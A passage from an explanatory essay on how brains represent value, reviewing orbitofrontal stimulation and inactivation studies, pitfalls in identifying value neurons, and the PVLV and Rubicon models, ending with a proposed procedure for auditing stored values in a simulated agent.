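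*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a way to write down such a rule. It measures a drive by the body's distance from its ideal level. In a simplified version, the value of an outcome is the distance before it minus the distance after. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10, and a cue always predicts a drink that adds 4. The last column of the table gives the value an animal would have stored if it had learned about the cue only while its sodium was at the ideal level.

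| Sodium state | Level now | Distance from 10 now | Distance after the drink | Cue's value now | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In balance | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Slightly low | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Depleted | 4 | 6 | 2 | +4 | −4 |

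## Whether the decoded signals drive choice, and where else value appears

When a thirsty mouse drinks its fill, its neural activity and its choices change together. That doesn't show that the neurons cause the choices, because both could depend on activity elsewhere in the brain. Value signals can also guide learning, emotion, attention and movement as well as choice, Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari (2020) in *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*. Several laboratories have therefore altered OFC activity to see whether choices change.

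### Electrical stimulation in monkeys

In some visual areas, neighbouring neurons share a preference, so a small electric current can bias perception. Stimulating V5, for example, makes a monkey more likely to report the direction of motion that the nearby neurons prefer. In the OFC, offer value cells for different juices lie side by side, so a current should make both juices seem better and might not favour either.

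In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues used range adaptation to get round this problem. Suppose juice A's value runs from 0 to 12 and juice B's from 0 to 4, and each group of offer value cells uses 12 spikes per second to cover its range. One extra spike per second then represents 1 unit of value for A but a third of a unit for B. If a current adds 1.5 spikes per second to every cell, A gains 1.5 units and B gains 0.5. A monkey that was indifferent between an offer of A and an offer of B should now prefer the offer of A.

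On about half the trials in 97 sessions with two monkeys, the researchers passed 50 microamps through the OFC for one second while both offers were on the screen. The current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range. Across sessions, the correlation between the shift and the difference in range was at least 0.34, so range accounted for only about an eighth of the variation. But the theory had predicted the direction of the effect, and if the current had merely distracted the monkeys, there would be no reason for their choices to shift towards the juice with the wider range.

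That juice was often the one the monkey chose more frequently, but the effect persisted in 31 sessions where the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly. This makes it less likely that confused monkeys were simply defaulting to their usual choice. In 33 pairs of sessions, the researchers kept the electrode position and the juices the same but changed the range of amounts on offer, and the bias tended to change with the range. The monkeys also responded faster during stimulation, as they normally do when the offers are better.

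In a second experiment, the offers appeared one after the other, and the researchers used currents of 100 microamps or more. Stimulation during either offer made monkeys favour the other, so the current seems to have disrupted the valuation of the juice on screen. Stimulation during the second offer also made choices less consistent. The monkeys could compare the offers only once they had seen both, so the current may have disrupted the comparison too. But a current this strong can affect nearby fibres that connect other regions, so the comparison might take place outside the OFC.

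*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) addressed this with currents of only 5 to 15 microamps, which should affect little beyond the OFC. The table combines the results of both studies.

| Current (microamps) | Bias towards the juice with the wider range | Bias against the offer on screen during stimulation | Less consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
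| 5–15 | No | Little or none | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 | Weak | Little or none | No |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 or more | No | Strongest | Yes, during the second offer |

The weakest current made choices less consistent in 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, but not in 49 sessions with stimulation during the first. It did not change the juices' relative value, slow the monkeys down, or make them more likely to abandon trials, pick one side or repeat their last choice. These results suggest that the current interfered with the comparison of the two offers. It might instead have disturbed the monkeys' memory of the first offer, which would also make choices less consistent only when stimulation came during the second.

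Oddly, the weakest current made choices less consistent, but 25 and 50 microamps did not. The researchers suggest that very weak currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons, which upsets the circuit's balance of excitation and inhibition, while intermediate currents excite both inhibitory and excitatory neurons. They did not test this explanation.

Stimulation shows that OFC activity can influence a choice, but it doesn't show whether a monkey needs the OFC to choose. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, tested this by injecting a drug that silences OFC neurons. Two monkeys chose between options that differed in the amount of liquid and the number of trials they had to complete to get it. With the OFC silenced on both sides, they chose the worse option more often when the two were close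 in value, but chose about as well as before when the values clearly differed. Other regions must therefore be able to support easy decisions.

### Conflicting results in rodents

The strongest evidence against a general role for the OFC in choice comes from Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) used light to silence the lateral OFC in rats. This disrupted the rats' response to devaluation but left their economic choices intact.

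*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) then repeated the laboratory's choice test with the medial OFC. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of food pellets on offer, such as one banana pellet against three bacon pellets. The rats' preferences were stable and transitive, and some rats would give up a preferred pellet only for more than eight of another flavour. Silencing the medial OFC in six rats changed the average indifference point by 0.3%, and the experiment could have detected a change of about 10%. Silencing did affect the same rats in a different task, where each reward required more work than the last, so the light used to silence the region was evidently working.

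Kuwabara and colleagues found the opposite in mice choosing between water and sugar water. They silenced the lateral orbital area, the part of the rodent OFC most like the monkey's central OFC, by using light to activate its inhibitory neurons. In all seven mice, choices became less consistent and the relative value of the two drinks varied erratically from session to session. Most of the mice also relied more on simple patterns, such as favouring one side or repeating the last choice. The same light did not have these effects in three mice without the light-sensitive protein.

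The virus that delivered the protein had spread into neighbouring areas, including some that process smell, and smells signalled the offers. The impairment was greater in mice with more infection in the lateral orbital area, but with only five mice and 12 areas, this comparison provides little evidence about which area was responsible.

Kuwabara and colleagues suggest that the 2017 rat experiment did not silence the OFC well enough, because the rats did the choice test before the devaluation test, when the virus had had less time to work. This objection is reasonable for that experiment but doesn't explain later ones. Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, waited 10 to 12 weeks after surgery and again found that rats could make familiar choices with the lateral OFC silenced.

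They also tested whether practice had turned these choices into habits. A rat might have learned a separate response to each combination of symbols, such as touching the right screen when it showed four crescents and the left showed one triangle. The researchers therefore offered familiar foods in new combinations of amounts, such as three pellets against six. The rats chose in line with their existing preferences, and silencing the lateral OFC did not measurably change this. Silencing the medial OFC had an uncertain effect that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

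The result was different when the researchers paired two familiar foods that the rats had never had to choose between. Even normal rats took some time to settle on a preference, and silencing the lateral OFC made this harder. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues had earlier found, in *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2019), that silencing the OFC also disrupted choices after one of the foods changed in value. Rats thus seem to need the OFC to establish or revise a preference, but not to use one they already have.

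Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, did find an impairment in rats choosing between different amounts of blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water. When the researchers silenced the OFC while the cues were on the screen, the 12 rats chose the larger reward less reliably, and their flavour preferences no longer matched those on normal trials. But when only one cue appeared, the rats with a silenced OFC still responded faster to cues for larger rewards. They could apparently see the cues and remember their value, but had trouble choosing between them.

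The researchers traced part of this effect to the fibres from the OFC to the dorsomedial striatum. Silencing these fibres impaired choices based on amount but left flavour preferences intact, so information about flavour probably leaves the OFC by another route. The researchers could decode the rat's choice of side from both regions. The OFC signal came about 24 milliseconds before the striatal one when the rat chose the larger reward, but about 45 milliseconds after it when the rat chose the smaller one. Balewski, Knudsen and Wallis had found an early choice signal in the monkey caudate even though their monkeys usually chose well, so this order may not hold in other species or tasks.

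### A value signal for learning

An animal can also use an expected value to calculate the prediction errors it learns from. Miller and colleagues designed a task that separates this use of value from its use in choosing.

A rat first chose between two ports. One led to a left-hand reward port on 80% of trials and a right-hand one on 20%, and the other did the reverse. The rat then had to enter whichever reward port became available. One reward port delivered water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The rat learns the values of the reward ports from experience and calculates the values of the choice ports from them. If it currently values the left reward port at 0.7 and the right one at 0.3, the choice port that usually leads left is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the other is worth 0.38.

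The researchers recorded 477 units from the OFC of six rats. The value of the reward port the rat visited affected the firing of 170 units (36%). The difference in value between the choice ports, which the rat would need to make its choice, affected only 34 (7%). A decoder trained on these units would therefore mostly read the reward the rat was about to receive rather than the comparison behind its choice.

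In nine other rats, the researchers silenced the OFC at different times. Silencing it while the rat received the outcome made the next choice less sensitive to earlier outcomes, but silencing it between the outcome and the next choice had no measurable effect. The details suggest what the OFC contributes. In a simplified form of the learning rule they used,

new value = a × old value + b × reward + (1 − a − b) × average reward

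where reward is 1 if water arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Take an average reward of 0.5, with a and b both at 0.5. After a reward, a port previously worth 0.8 is now worth 0.9, and one previously worth 0.2 is worth 0.6, so the rat's earlier experience still makes a difference of 0.3. If silencing the OFC reduces a to 0.1, the new values are 0.78 and 0.72. Earlier experience now makes a difference of only 0.06, while the latest reward counts for as much as before. The rats showed this pattern. Silencing did not measurably change the influence of the current outcome, but it weakened the influence of the previous two.

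Miller and colleagues conclude that the OFC supplies the old value to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. But their task had only one kind of reward, a drop of water of fixed size, so it can't show whether the OFC helps rats choose between different foods.

### Species, task and training

Differences between species can't fully explain these disagreements, because silencing the OFC impaired choice in one laboratory's rats but not in another's. Differences between tasks explain more. In the monkey stimulation experiments and the mouse experiment, the animals chose between drinks whose value depended on their own preferences, while Miller's rats had to track changing probabilities.

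The amount of training probably matters too. Gore and colleagues trained their rats with one cue at a time and showed pairs of cues only in the test sessions, so their task resembled the new pairings for which Gardner's rats needed the lateral OFC. The two laboratories may have measured different stages of the same process, in which the OFC helps form a preference that other regions can later use. Training explains the monkey results less easily, because those animals had practised extensively. But an electrical current adds misleading activity, which could disturb a choice even if the brain could manage without the OFC. When Setogawa and colleagues silenced the OFC in monkeys, it impaired only difficult choices.

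Where and when researchers intervene also affects the result. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* (2015) reports that two areas of the monkey OFC about 5 mm apart have different roles in devaluation. Monkeys needed the posterior area while they ate their fill of a food, when its value had to change, and the anterior area later, when they chose. An experiment that silenced only one area at a single stage could easily miss the other's contribution.

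### Neurons that only seem to encode value

All these experiments assume that neurons in the region encode value. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein questioned the evidence for this in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018). The paper concerns striatal neurons that appear to track the value of one action, such as pressing the left lever, as an animal learns how often that action is rewarded.

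In such experiments, an action's value changes slowly because each estimate starts from the previous one. A neuron's firing also drifts over a session, for example because the animal tires or the electrode moves. Two slowly drifting quantities often rise or fall together by chance.

Standard statistical tests don't allow for this, because they treat every trial as independent evidence. With 200 independent trials, the correlation between a neuron's firing and an unrelated value typically differs from zero by about 0.07. The usual test counts anything beyond 0.14 as significant, which happens by chance 5% of the time. If the firing and the value each keep 80% of their deviation from the average from one trial to the next, chance correlations typically reach about 0.15, and roughly 36% of unrelated neurons pass the test.

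Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random and tested them against the action values of a simulated learner. Around two in five were wrongly classified as action-value neurons, although testing two actions at the 5% level should produce only about 10%. They also tested recordings from animals that were not learning action values. Roughly a third of neurons from the motor cortex of monkeys qualified, as did about a quarter from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

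They also described a problem that would remain even without drift. Suppose a neuron encodes how strongly the animal prefers left to right, which depends on the value of left minus the value of right. Its firing should correlate with both values, positively with one and negatively with the other. If noise leaves only a 50% chance of detecting each correlation, independently of the other, exactly one will be significant half the time. A researcher would then conclude that the neuron encodes the value of a single action.

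One remedy for drift is to compare each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions. Those values drift in the same way but can't have influenced the neuron, so a neuron that really encodes value should match its own session's values better than most of the others. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to recordings from the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, they no longer detected action values. A better remedy is to run experiments that present cues of known value in random order, so that value jumps from trial to trial in a way that slow drift can't mimic.

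Many of the OFC experiments already meet this standard. The amounts in the juice-choice task varied unpredictably from trial to trial, so drift is unlikely to have produced the offer value cells. Miller's task is more vulnerable because its reward probabilities stayed the same for many trials. The researchers controlled for this by shifting the trial labels around the session as if it were a loop, which preserves the drift but breaks the link between the labels and the neuron's activity. The 36% of units they reported passed a 1% threshold based on these shifted data.

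Evidence for action values in the striatum may also hold up under stricter tests. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus with several methods that allow for drift. They still found more action-value signals than expected by chance, mixed with signals for other variables. The earlier percentages were probably too high, but drift doesn't seem to explain all of the signals.

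### Salience and attention

A good offer also attracts attention, so in an experiment that uses only rewards, a neuron that responds to salience (how important something is, whether good or bad) could look like a value neuron. Adding a punishment separates salience from value, much as the threat of quinine separated value from motivation in rats. A salience neuron should respond strongly to cues for both a large reward and a severe penalty.

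Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson compared reward and penalty cues in *In monkeys making value-based decisions, LIP neurons encode cue salience and not action value* (2012). They recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps direct the eyes and where earlier studies had reported neurons that encode the value of eye movements. The neurons fired strongly for cues that predicted either a large reward or a large penalty. A decoder trained only on rewards would therefore have assigned a high value to a cue for a large penalty, which the monkey wanted to avoid.

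A similar test gave stronger evidence for value signals in the OFC. In *Neuronal activity related to reward value and motivation in primate frontal cortex* (2004), Roesch and Olson combined promised rewards with threatened penalties. OFC activity reflected the value of what the monkey expected, while activity in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, reflected the monkey's motivation. This makes salience an unlikely explanation for OFC value signals in general. Attention can still change which option those signals represent, as Ferro and colleagues found when monkeys looked at the places where gambles had been.

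### Reward signals across the brain

A real value signal may not be specific to the region where researchers found it. In *Ubiquity and specificity of reinforcement signals throughout the human brain*, Timothy Vickery, Marvin Chun and Daeyeol Lee (2011) scanned people as they played simple games, such as rock-paper-scissors, against a computer. They used multivoxel pattern analysis to decode whether the person had just won or lost from activity in small patches of the brain. This worked in nearly every subdivision of grey matter, including areas not usually considered part of a reward system.

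A win differs from a loss in many ways besides its value. It may make a person more alert, change what they plan to do next, or trigger the release of chemicals such as dopamine that affect large parts of the brain. Decoding wins and losses from the visual cortex therefore doesn't show that the visual cortex calculates value. Likewise, decoding them from the OFC would not be evidence that the OFC has a special role.

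Recordings from single neurons also show widespread responses to reward. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain areas and more than 620,000 units. The mice turned a wheel to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. They received sugar water for correct responses, and a burst of noise and a delay for errors.

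Signals for the visual stimulus were at first mostly confined to visual areas, but activity related to the upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere. Responses to receiving and consuming the reward were also widespread. Mice lick when they receive a drink, so some of this activity must reflect licking and tasting. The mice also did not choose between different rewards, so the map shows where rewards affect activity but not where the brain represents subjective value.

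*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites evidence that neurons in numerous brain regions represent the subjective values of offered and chosen goods. But when Gore and colleagues silenced two regions where earlier studies had found value-related activity, the mediodorsal thalamus and the prelimbic cortex (part of the medial prefrontal cortex), they saw no noticeable effect on rats' choices. Silencing the OFC or the dorsomedial striatum did affect choices. Value thus seems to be decodable from more regions than the animal needs for a particular decision, although other regions may also compensate when one is silenced.

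### Does the brain compute economic value?

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021) that the brain does not, by default, represent value on a single numerical scale and use it to choose. They do not dispute that many neurons' firing correlates with subjective value.

Part of their argument comes from economics. An animal whose choices are consistent behaves as if it were comparing values, but it could be following a simple rule instead. For example, a monkey might take the larger amount unless it dislikes the juice, or compare options one feature at a time. Psychologists have explained many human decisions with such rules, none of which requires a total value for each option.

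Hayden and Niv also propose that animals can learn directly what to do, without first learning what each option is worth. Such a learner has a tendency to choose each option, which increases when the choice turns out well. Suppose its tendencies are 2 for the left option and 1 for the right, and the probability of choosing left is

1 / (1 + e^−(left − right))

An animal with a tendency of 7 to choose left and 6 to choose right will choose left 73% of the time, as it would with any other pair that differs by 1, because only the difference matters. These tendencies don't measure how much reward either option brings. Yet a neuron whose activity followed the tendency to choose left would correlate with the value of left in most experiments, since animals come to favour what rewards them.

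The stimulation experiments are the best evidence against this argument. Ballesta and colleagues predicted which juice a current would bias choices toward by assuming that neurons encode each juice's value on a graded scale that adapts to that juice's range of values. Simple rules such as "take the larger amount" would not predict this result. Barack also cites models in which networks of cells like those in the OFC can make value-based choices, though this shows only that the brain could work this way.

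These results do not establish that the brain values everything on one scale. The monkeys chose only between drinks, and a graded signal for each drink might be useful in that task without extending to food, money or company.

Gardner's experiments with new offers provide evidence for both sides. The rats chose sensibly between amounts they had never seen together, which a learned response to each pair of symbols can't explain. They also changed their choices immediately after a food changed in value, before they could have learned new tendencies. But when two familiar foods were paired for the first time, the rats needed time to work out which they preferred. They should have known at once if each food already had a value on a common scale. Rats may therefore construct some values only when a choice requires them. If so, a decoder would find no settled preference between those foods before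 the choice.

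## What a PVLV-style agent stores in each part

Neuroscientists have to discover which values an animal's brain holds before a choice and which it constructs during one. The designers of a PVLV-based agent would settle much of this in advance by deciding what each part can store. Randall O'Reilly's laboratory developed PVLV to explain the brief bursts and pauses in dopamine neuron firing. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) describes a detailed version and reports 12 simulations of conditioning experiments used to test it.

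### One cue through the model

Suppose a bell always comes before food. A simulated trial has five time steps of 100 milliseconds each. The bell starts at the second step and the food arrives at the fourth.

The model's BLA has separate groups of units for four rewards, such as food and water, and for four punishments, such as electric shock. Food activates the food group directly, and the connection from the bell to that group then strengthens. After enough trials, the bell activates the food group by itself. The rule for changing a connection's weight, or strength, is

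change in weight = ε × x × (1 + |δ|) × (y_now − y_before)

ε is the learning rate, x is the activity of the bell's input one step earlier, and |δ| is the size of the dopamine signal, whether a burst or a pause. The last term is the change in the food unit's activity since the previous step, including any effect of dopamine. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the bell's input is 1 and the dopamine signal is 0.5. If food raises the unit's activity from 0.2 to 0.8, the weight grows by 0.1 × 1 × (1 + 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.09. Once the bell alone raises the activity to 0.8, the food causes no further increase and the weight stops growing.

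Each group also has extinction units, which learn that an outcome is not coming. Learning from an absence is difficult because many outcomes are absent on every trial. If the bell rings and no food comes, that should count as evidence against food but not against water, which the bell never predicted. The model therefore lets extinction units learn only about outcomes that the BLA currently predicts.

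The central amygdala then subtracts the evidence against each outcome from the evidence for it. If the evidence for food is 0.9 and the evidence against it is 0.2, the net value is 0.7. The model adds up the net values for all four rewards and passes on only increases in the total. The bell therefore causes a burst of dopamine when it starts, but the burst doesn't last as long as the bell.

The BLA also sends the expectation of food to the OFC. In the theory, the OFC keeps this expectation active until the food arrives and passes it, along with the food's expected timing, to the ventral striatum. One set of ventral striatal units learns to inhibit the dopamine neurons when the food is due. If the food is worth 1 and these units predict 0.9, the food causes a dopamine burst of only 0.1. If no food comes, nothing offsets the prediction. The prediction then activates the lateral habenula, a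 small region that makes dopamine neurons pause, and the dopamine signal is about −0.9.

In PVLV, the ventral striatum predicts both when a reward will come and how large it will be. The rat experiment by Takahashi and colleagues suggests that the real ventral striatum mainly supplies the timing. An agent built on PVLV would still work as designed, but its "ventral striatum" might store something the real one doesn't.

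The amygdala can raise dopamine in this model but can't lower it. When a cue predicts a punishment or a missing reward, a second set of ventral striatal units immediately responds to the cue and activates the habenula, which lowers dopamine. To find out what an agent has learned to avoid, an auditor would therefore have to look in the ventral striatum as well as in the amygdala.

### Where the labels disappear

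Food and water have separate units in the BLA, the central amygdala and the ventral striatum. The model keeps the two separate until the last step, when it combines everything into a single dopamine signal. A signal of 0.9 at the bell could come from a strong expectation of food, an equally strong expectation of water, or expectations of 0.5 for one and 0.4 for the other.

The single number can be misleading, as a simulation by Mollick and colleagues shows. They first trained the model to expect one reward after cue A. They then presented A together with a new cue, X, and delivered a different reward of the same size, as if replacing chocolate milk with vanilla. The expected and actual rewards activated different amygdala units, which together produced a burst of dopamine even though the new reward was no better than the old one. The model learned to associate X with the new reward.

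The model also learned more about A, which then caused a larger dopamine burst than before. Someone who could see only the dopamine signal would conclude that A now predicted a better reward, but the amygdala units would show that A was now linked to two rewards, each as large as the original. The same mechanism might explain why the human midbrain responded when Howard and Kahnt switched between equally pleasant odours.

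The model can almost completely cancel the dopamine burst for an expected reward, but an expected punishment still causes a pause in dopamine firing. Mollick and colleagues built in this asymmetry to match recordings from monkeys. As a result, the size of the dopamine response at the outcome doesn't measure surprise the same way for food and shock.

### What the 2020 model leaves out

Mollick and colleagues' program supplies the ventral striatum with a signal that specifies the cue, the outcome and the time that has passed, and resets this signal when a reward arrives. They did not simulate the OFC's active maintenance of an expectation, so the simulations can't show whether an OFC layer would hold on to the right expectation, or for how long. In an agent that had to maintain expectations itself, the OFC could lose an expectation or keep one that no longer applied.

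The model has no drives, so it assigns food the same value before and after a meal. It also doesn't choose between actions; its main output is the dopamine signal. Mollick and colleagues leave out the cortical processes that let animals infer a cue's new value from a change in another cue.

The modellers also simplified the BLA by grouping all the units for one outcome together. In the real BLA, neurons with different preferences are mostly intermingled, and recordings suggest that learning there involves complex patterns across many cells. The modellers chose the tidy labels, and an agent with a more realistic BLA would be harder to read. The simulations' match to animal data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because the modellers designed PVLV to reproduce many of these results.

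### What Rubicon adds

Rubicon puts PVLV inside an agent that has drives and pursues goals. The agent compares possible goals before committing to one. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's web page *Rubicon* explains that the name refers to Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, which committed him to a course of action. Several frontal layers, named after brain areas, hold different parts of the goal.

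| Layer | What it represents |
|---|---|
| OFC | The specific outcome, such as food or water |
| Infralimbic cortex | The outcome's abstract value |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | Costs such as effort and uncertainty |
| Prelimbic cortex | Net utility, which combines value and costs |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | The plan of action |

Computational Cognitive Neuroscience defines net utility as outcome value minus costs. If food is worth 0.9 but takes 0.6 of effort to reach, its net utility is 0.3. A closer snack worth 0.5 that takes only 0.1 of effort has a net utility of 0.4. The agent should therefore choose the snack, even though it values the food more. An auditor who recorded only the infralimbic layer would wrongly predict that the agent chooses the food.

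The program's documentation on pkg.go.dev gives the formula for reward. For each outcome, the program multiplies a fixed weight by the amount received and the current level of the matching drive, then adds the results. One unit of water with a weight of 1 is worth 0.8 when thirst is 0.8. The program then compresses the total so that it can't exceed 1:

reward value = 1 − 1 / (1 + g × total)

If the constant g is 1, a total of 0.8 becomes 0.44 and a total of 1.6 becomes 0.62, so doubling the water raises the reward value by only about 40%.

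The program also applies a minimum drive when it calculates a reward. If the minimum is 0.2, an agent that isn't thirsty gets a total reward of 0.2 from water instead of zero. This minimum doesn't appear in the activity of the drive units, so someone who recorded only those units would think the water had no value.

According to pkg.go.dev's *BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* (2022), a guide to an early version of Rubicon, the ventral striatum and ventral pallidum check whether a cue matches the agent's current drive, while the BLA need not do so and should just follow the cue. Real amygdalas seem to differ, since neurons in the mouse basal amygdala responded less to food cues after a meal. Rubicon's arrangement is useful to an auditor because the BLA should show what the agent has learned about a cue whether or not it currently needs the outcome, and the ventral striatum and pallidum should show whether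 it needs the outcome now.

*BOA = BG, OFC, ACC* (pkg.go.dev, 2025) describes a simulated rodent that chooses between the arms of a maze, each with a cue at its entrance and an outcome at its end. Activity in the OFC and anterior cingulate layers can still make the rodent commit to a cue that doesn't serve its current drive, such as a cue for water when it isn't thirsty. The developers count how often this happens. The drop in dopamine that follows such a mistake should make it less common.

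Value also works differently once the agent has committed to a goal. During selection, the agent compares costs and benefits cautiously. During pursuit, it gives more weight to finishing what it has started, and it keeps going unless the case for giving up becomes strong enough. The program calculates

probability of giving up = 1 / (1 + C/G)

where C is the total weight of the reasons to continue and G is the total weight of the reasons to give up. If C is 3 and G is 1, the probability is 25%. This is below the default threshold of 50%, so the agent continues. If G rises to 4.5, the probability is 60% and the agent may give up.

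Whether the agent continues a pursuit or gives up depends on the expected reward, the costs, and whether it is getting closer to the goal. The program also adds up the ventral striatum's predictions of reward during the pursuit. A high, steady total counts in favour of giving up because the reward should have arrived by then, but an auditor might take it as a sign that the agent was more motivated to get the reward.

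These goals typically last from seconds to minutes. In Rubicon, longer plans form a more diffuse background that influences which short goals the agent selects. Reading the goal layers could therefore reveal the agent's next step without revealing its longer plan.

Rubicon is also unfinished. Its website doesn't yet describe how the amygdala, PVLV and drives fit in, and according to the 2025 guide, the program doesn't discount rewards properly. Rubicon is therefore better evidence of how designers could arrange such an agent than of how well the arrangement works.

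### A worked example

A simplified example shows how a value that the agent has stored can differ from the value that guides it. It uses the delta rule, a classic learning rule that PVLV's own equations resemble:

w ← w + 0.2(r − w)

The arrow means "becomes". The weight w starts at zero, and r is 1 if the outcome arrives and 0 if it doesn't. A food cue that always leads to food has a weight of 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two, 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten.

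When the food stops coming, PVLV keeps the original weight and trains an opposing one, much as extinction neurons become active in the mouse amygdala. With only one weight, the value would fall back towards zero and the agent would forget what it had learned. In the simplified version, each trial without food raises the opposing weight by 0.2 times the remaining net value. After 10 such trials, the opposing weight is 0.80 and the net value is 0.89 − 0.80, or about 0.1. After 20 trials, the net value is 0.01, but the original weight is still 0.89.

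The full model behaves similarly. pkg.go.dev's *PVLV* (2023), a guide to running the simulations, includes instructions for inspecting the BLA's connections after extinction, when the weights from the cue are still strong. The dopamine response to the cue falls and can become negative, while acquisition units in the central amygdala stay active. An observer who measured only dopamine might conclude that the cue had become mildly unpleasant.

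A separate setting in Rubicon protects the original learning by making the BLA's acquisition weights fall at only 1% of the rate at which they rise. In the example, the food weight would fall by less than 0.01 over the 20 trials.

The hidden weight matters because extinction depends on context. Mollick and colleagues simulated experiments in which rats learned about a cue in one place, underwent extinction in the same place or another, and then had a test. The response stayed low when the test took place where extinction had happened, but returned in any other place, including a completely new one. In the model, context feeds only the extinction units, so changing the context stops them from opposing the original learning, which then drives the response again. They acknowledge that this is simpler than the real brain, where context also reaches acquisition neurons.

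The original learning can also return faster than it first developed. In the model, this happens mainly because the opposing weights weaken quickly once the food comes back. If they weaken twice as fast as the original weight grew, the food cue's net value rises from 0.01 to 0.79 in three trials, whereas it first took five trials to reach 0.67.

When water follows a cue on half of trials, the delta rule makes the cue's weight fluctuate around 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a trial with water and falls to 0.4 after a trial without it. The weight typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.17, so a single reading could be a poor estimate of the cue's average value. With a rate of 0.02, the typical difference would be only 0.05, but learning would take much longer.

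In PVLV itself, this value comes from the balance between acquisition and extinction units. An auditor should record both, because a value of 0.5 could come from acquisition at 0.5 with no extinction, or from acquisition at 0.9 opposed by extinction at 0.4. The value could rise sharply in a new context only in the second case.

A reading of 0.5 could also mean either a 50% chance of a full drink or a guaranteed half drink. These two cases produce different dopamine signals when the outcome is due. In the simulation with a 50% chance, the signal settled at about +0.5 when the reward came and −0.5 when it didn't. A half-sized drink that always came would eventually cause almost no response.

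The table combines these cases with a drive of either 0 or 1, and the last column is the net value multiplied by that drive. Under the table's assumptions, the opposing weight has no effect outside the room where extinction took place, and the water cue has a single weight.

| Cue and situation | Original weight | Active opposition | Net value | Drive | Value after applying the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
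| Food cue after training, hungry | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Food cue after training, not hungry | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Food cue after extinction, hungry, same room | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Food cue after extinction, hungry, new room | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Water cue, thirsty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Water cue, not thirsty | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the second, third and sixth rows, the agent would show little or no interest in the cue. That would change in the second and sixth rows as soon as the agent became hungry or thirsty, and in the third if the agent moved to another room. Recording the earlier stages would reveal this difference, which can't be seen by watching the agent in these situations.

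### The audit as a procedure

A value audit would look for such differences systematically. On a Rubicon-style agent, it could proceed as follows:

1. Save a copy of the agent and turn off learning, so that the audit doesn't change what it measures.
2. List the cues to test, the drives, and the contexts in which the agent might operate. Include contexts that it has never encountered.
3. Present every cue under every combination of drive levels in each context.
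4. Record each layer separately, from the BLA's acquisition and extinction units to net utility and dopamine.
5. Compare the stored weights with the net values, and the net values with those that remain after the drives have had their effect.
6. Repeat the tests while the agent is already pursuing a goal.
7. Let copies of the agent act, and check whether they choose what the readings predict.

The comparisons in step 5 can suggest why a cue currently has little influence. If the original weight is high but the net value is low, extinction is probably suppressing it. If the net value is high in the BLA but disappears in the ventral basal ganglia, the drive is absent. A high outcome value with low net utility would mean that the agent sees too many drawbacks to pursuing the outcome, and might pursue it if they were reduced.

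Testing every combination of 100 cues, three drives at five levels each and four contexts would take 100 × 5³ × 4 = 50,000 presentations. Pairs of cues would add many more, and they could matter because the sum of two expectations can produce a dopamine response that neither would cause alone. An audit on this scale would be impossible with an animal because it would be sated long before the end.

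### What full access makes possible

Access to the program would also remove several limits of brain recordings. The auditor could read every connection weight as well as every unit's activity. Herry and colleagues found that the old fear remained only by returning mice to the box where they had received shocks. In a PVLV-style agent, the auditor could see the surviving weight without such a test.

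Testing an animal also changes it. If an experimenter repeatedly presents a food cue without food, the animal's learned response to the cue weakens (extinction). If food follows the cue, the animal learns more and becomes less hungry. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, the program has a testing mode that leaves its weights unchanged. The program can also save its weights, so auditors could compare the same agent before and after a period of training.

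Drives are also easier to control. An auditor could directly set thirst to its maximum and hunger to zero, and test combinations the agent had never experienced. The sudden attraction of sodium-deficient rats to the salt lever shows why this would be useful. However, Rubicon's formula multiplies outcomes by drives, which can reduce a value to zero but can't make a negative value positive. To behave like those rats, an agent would need a separate reward pathway for sodium alongside its dislike of the taste.

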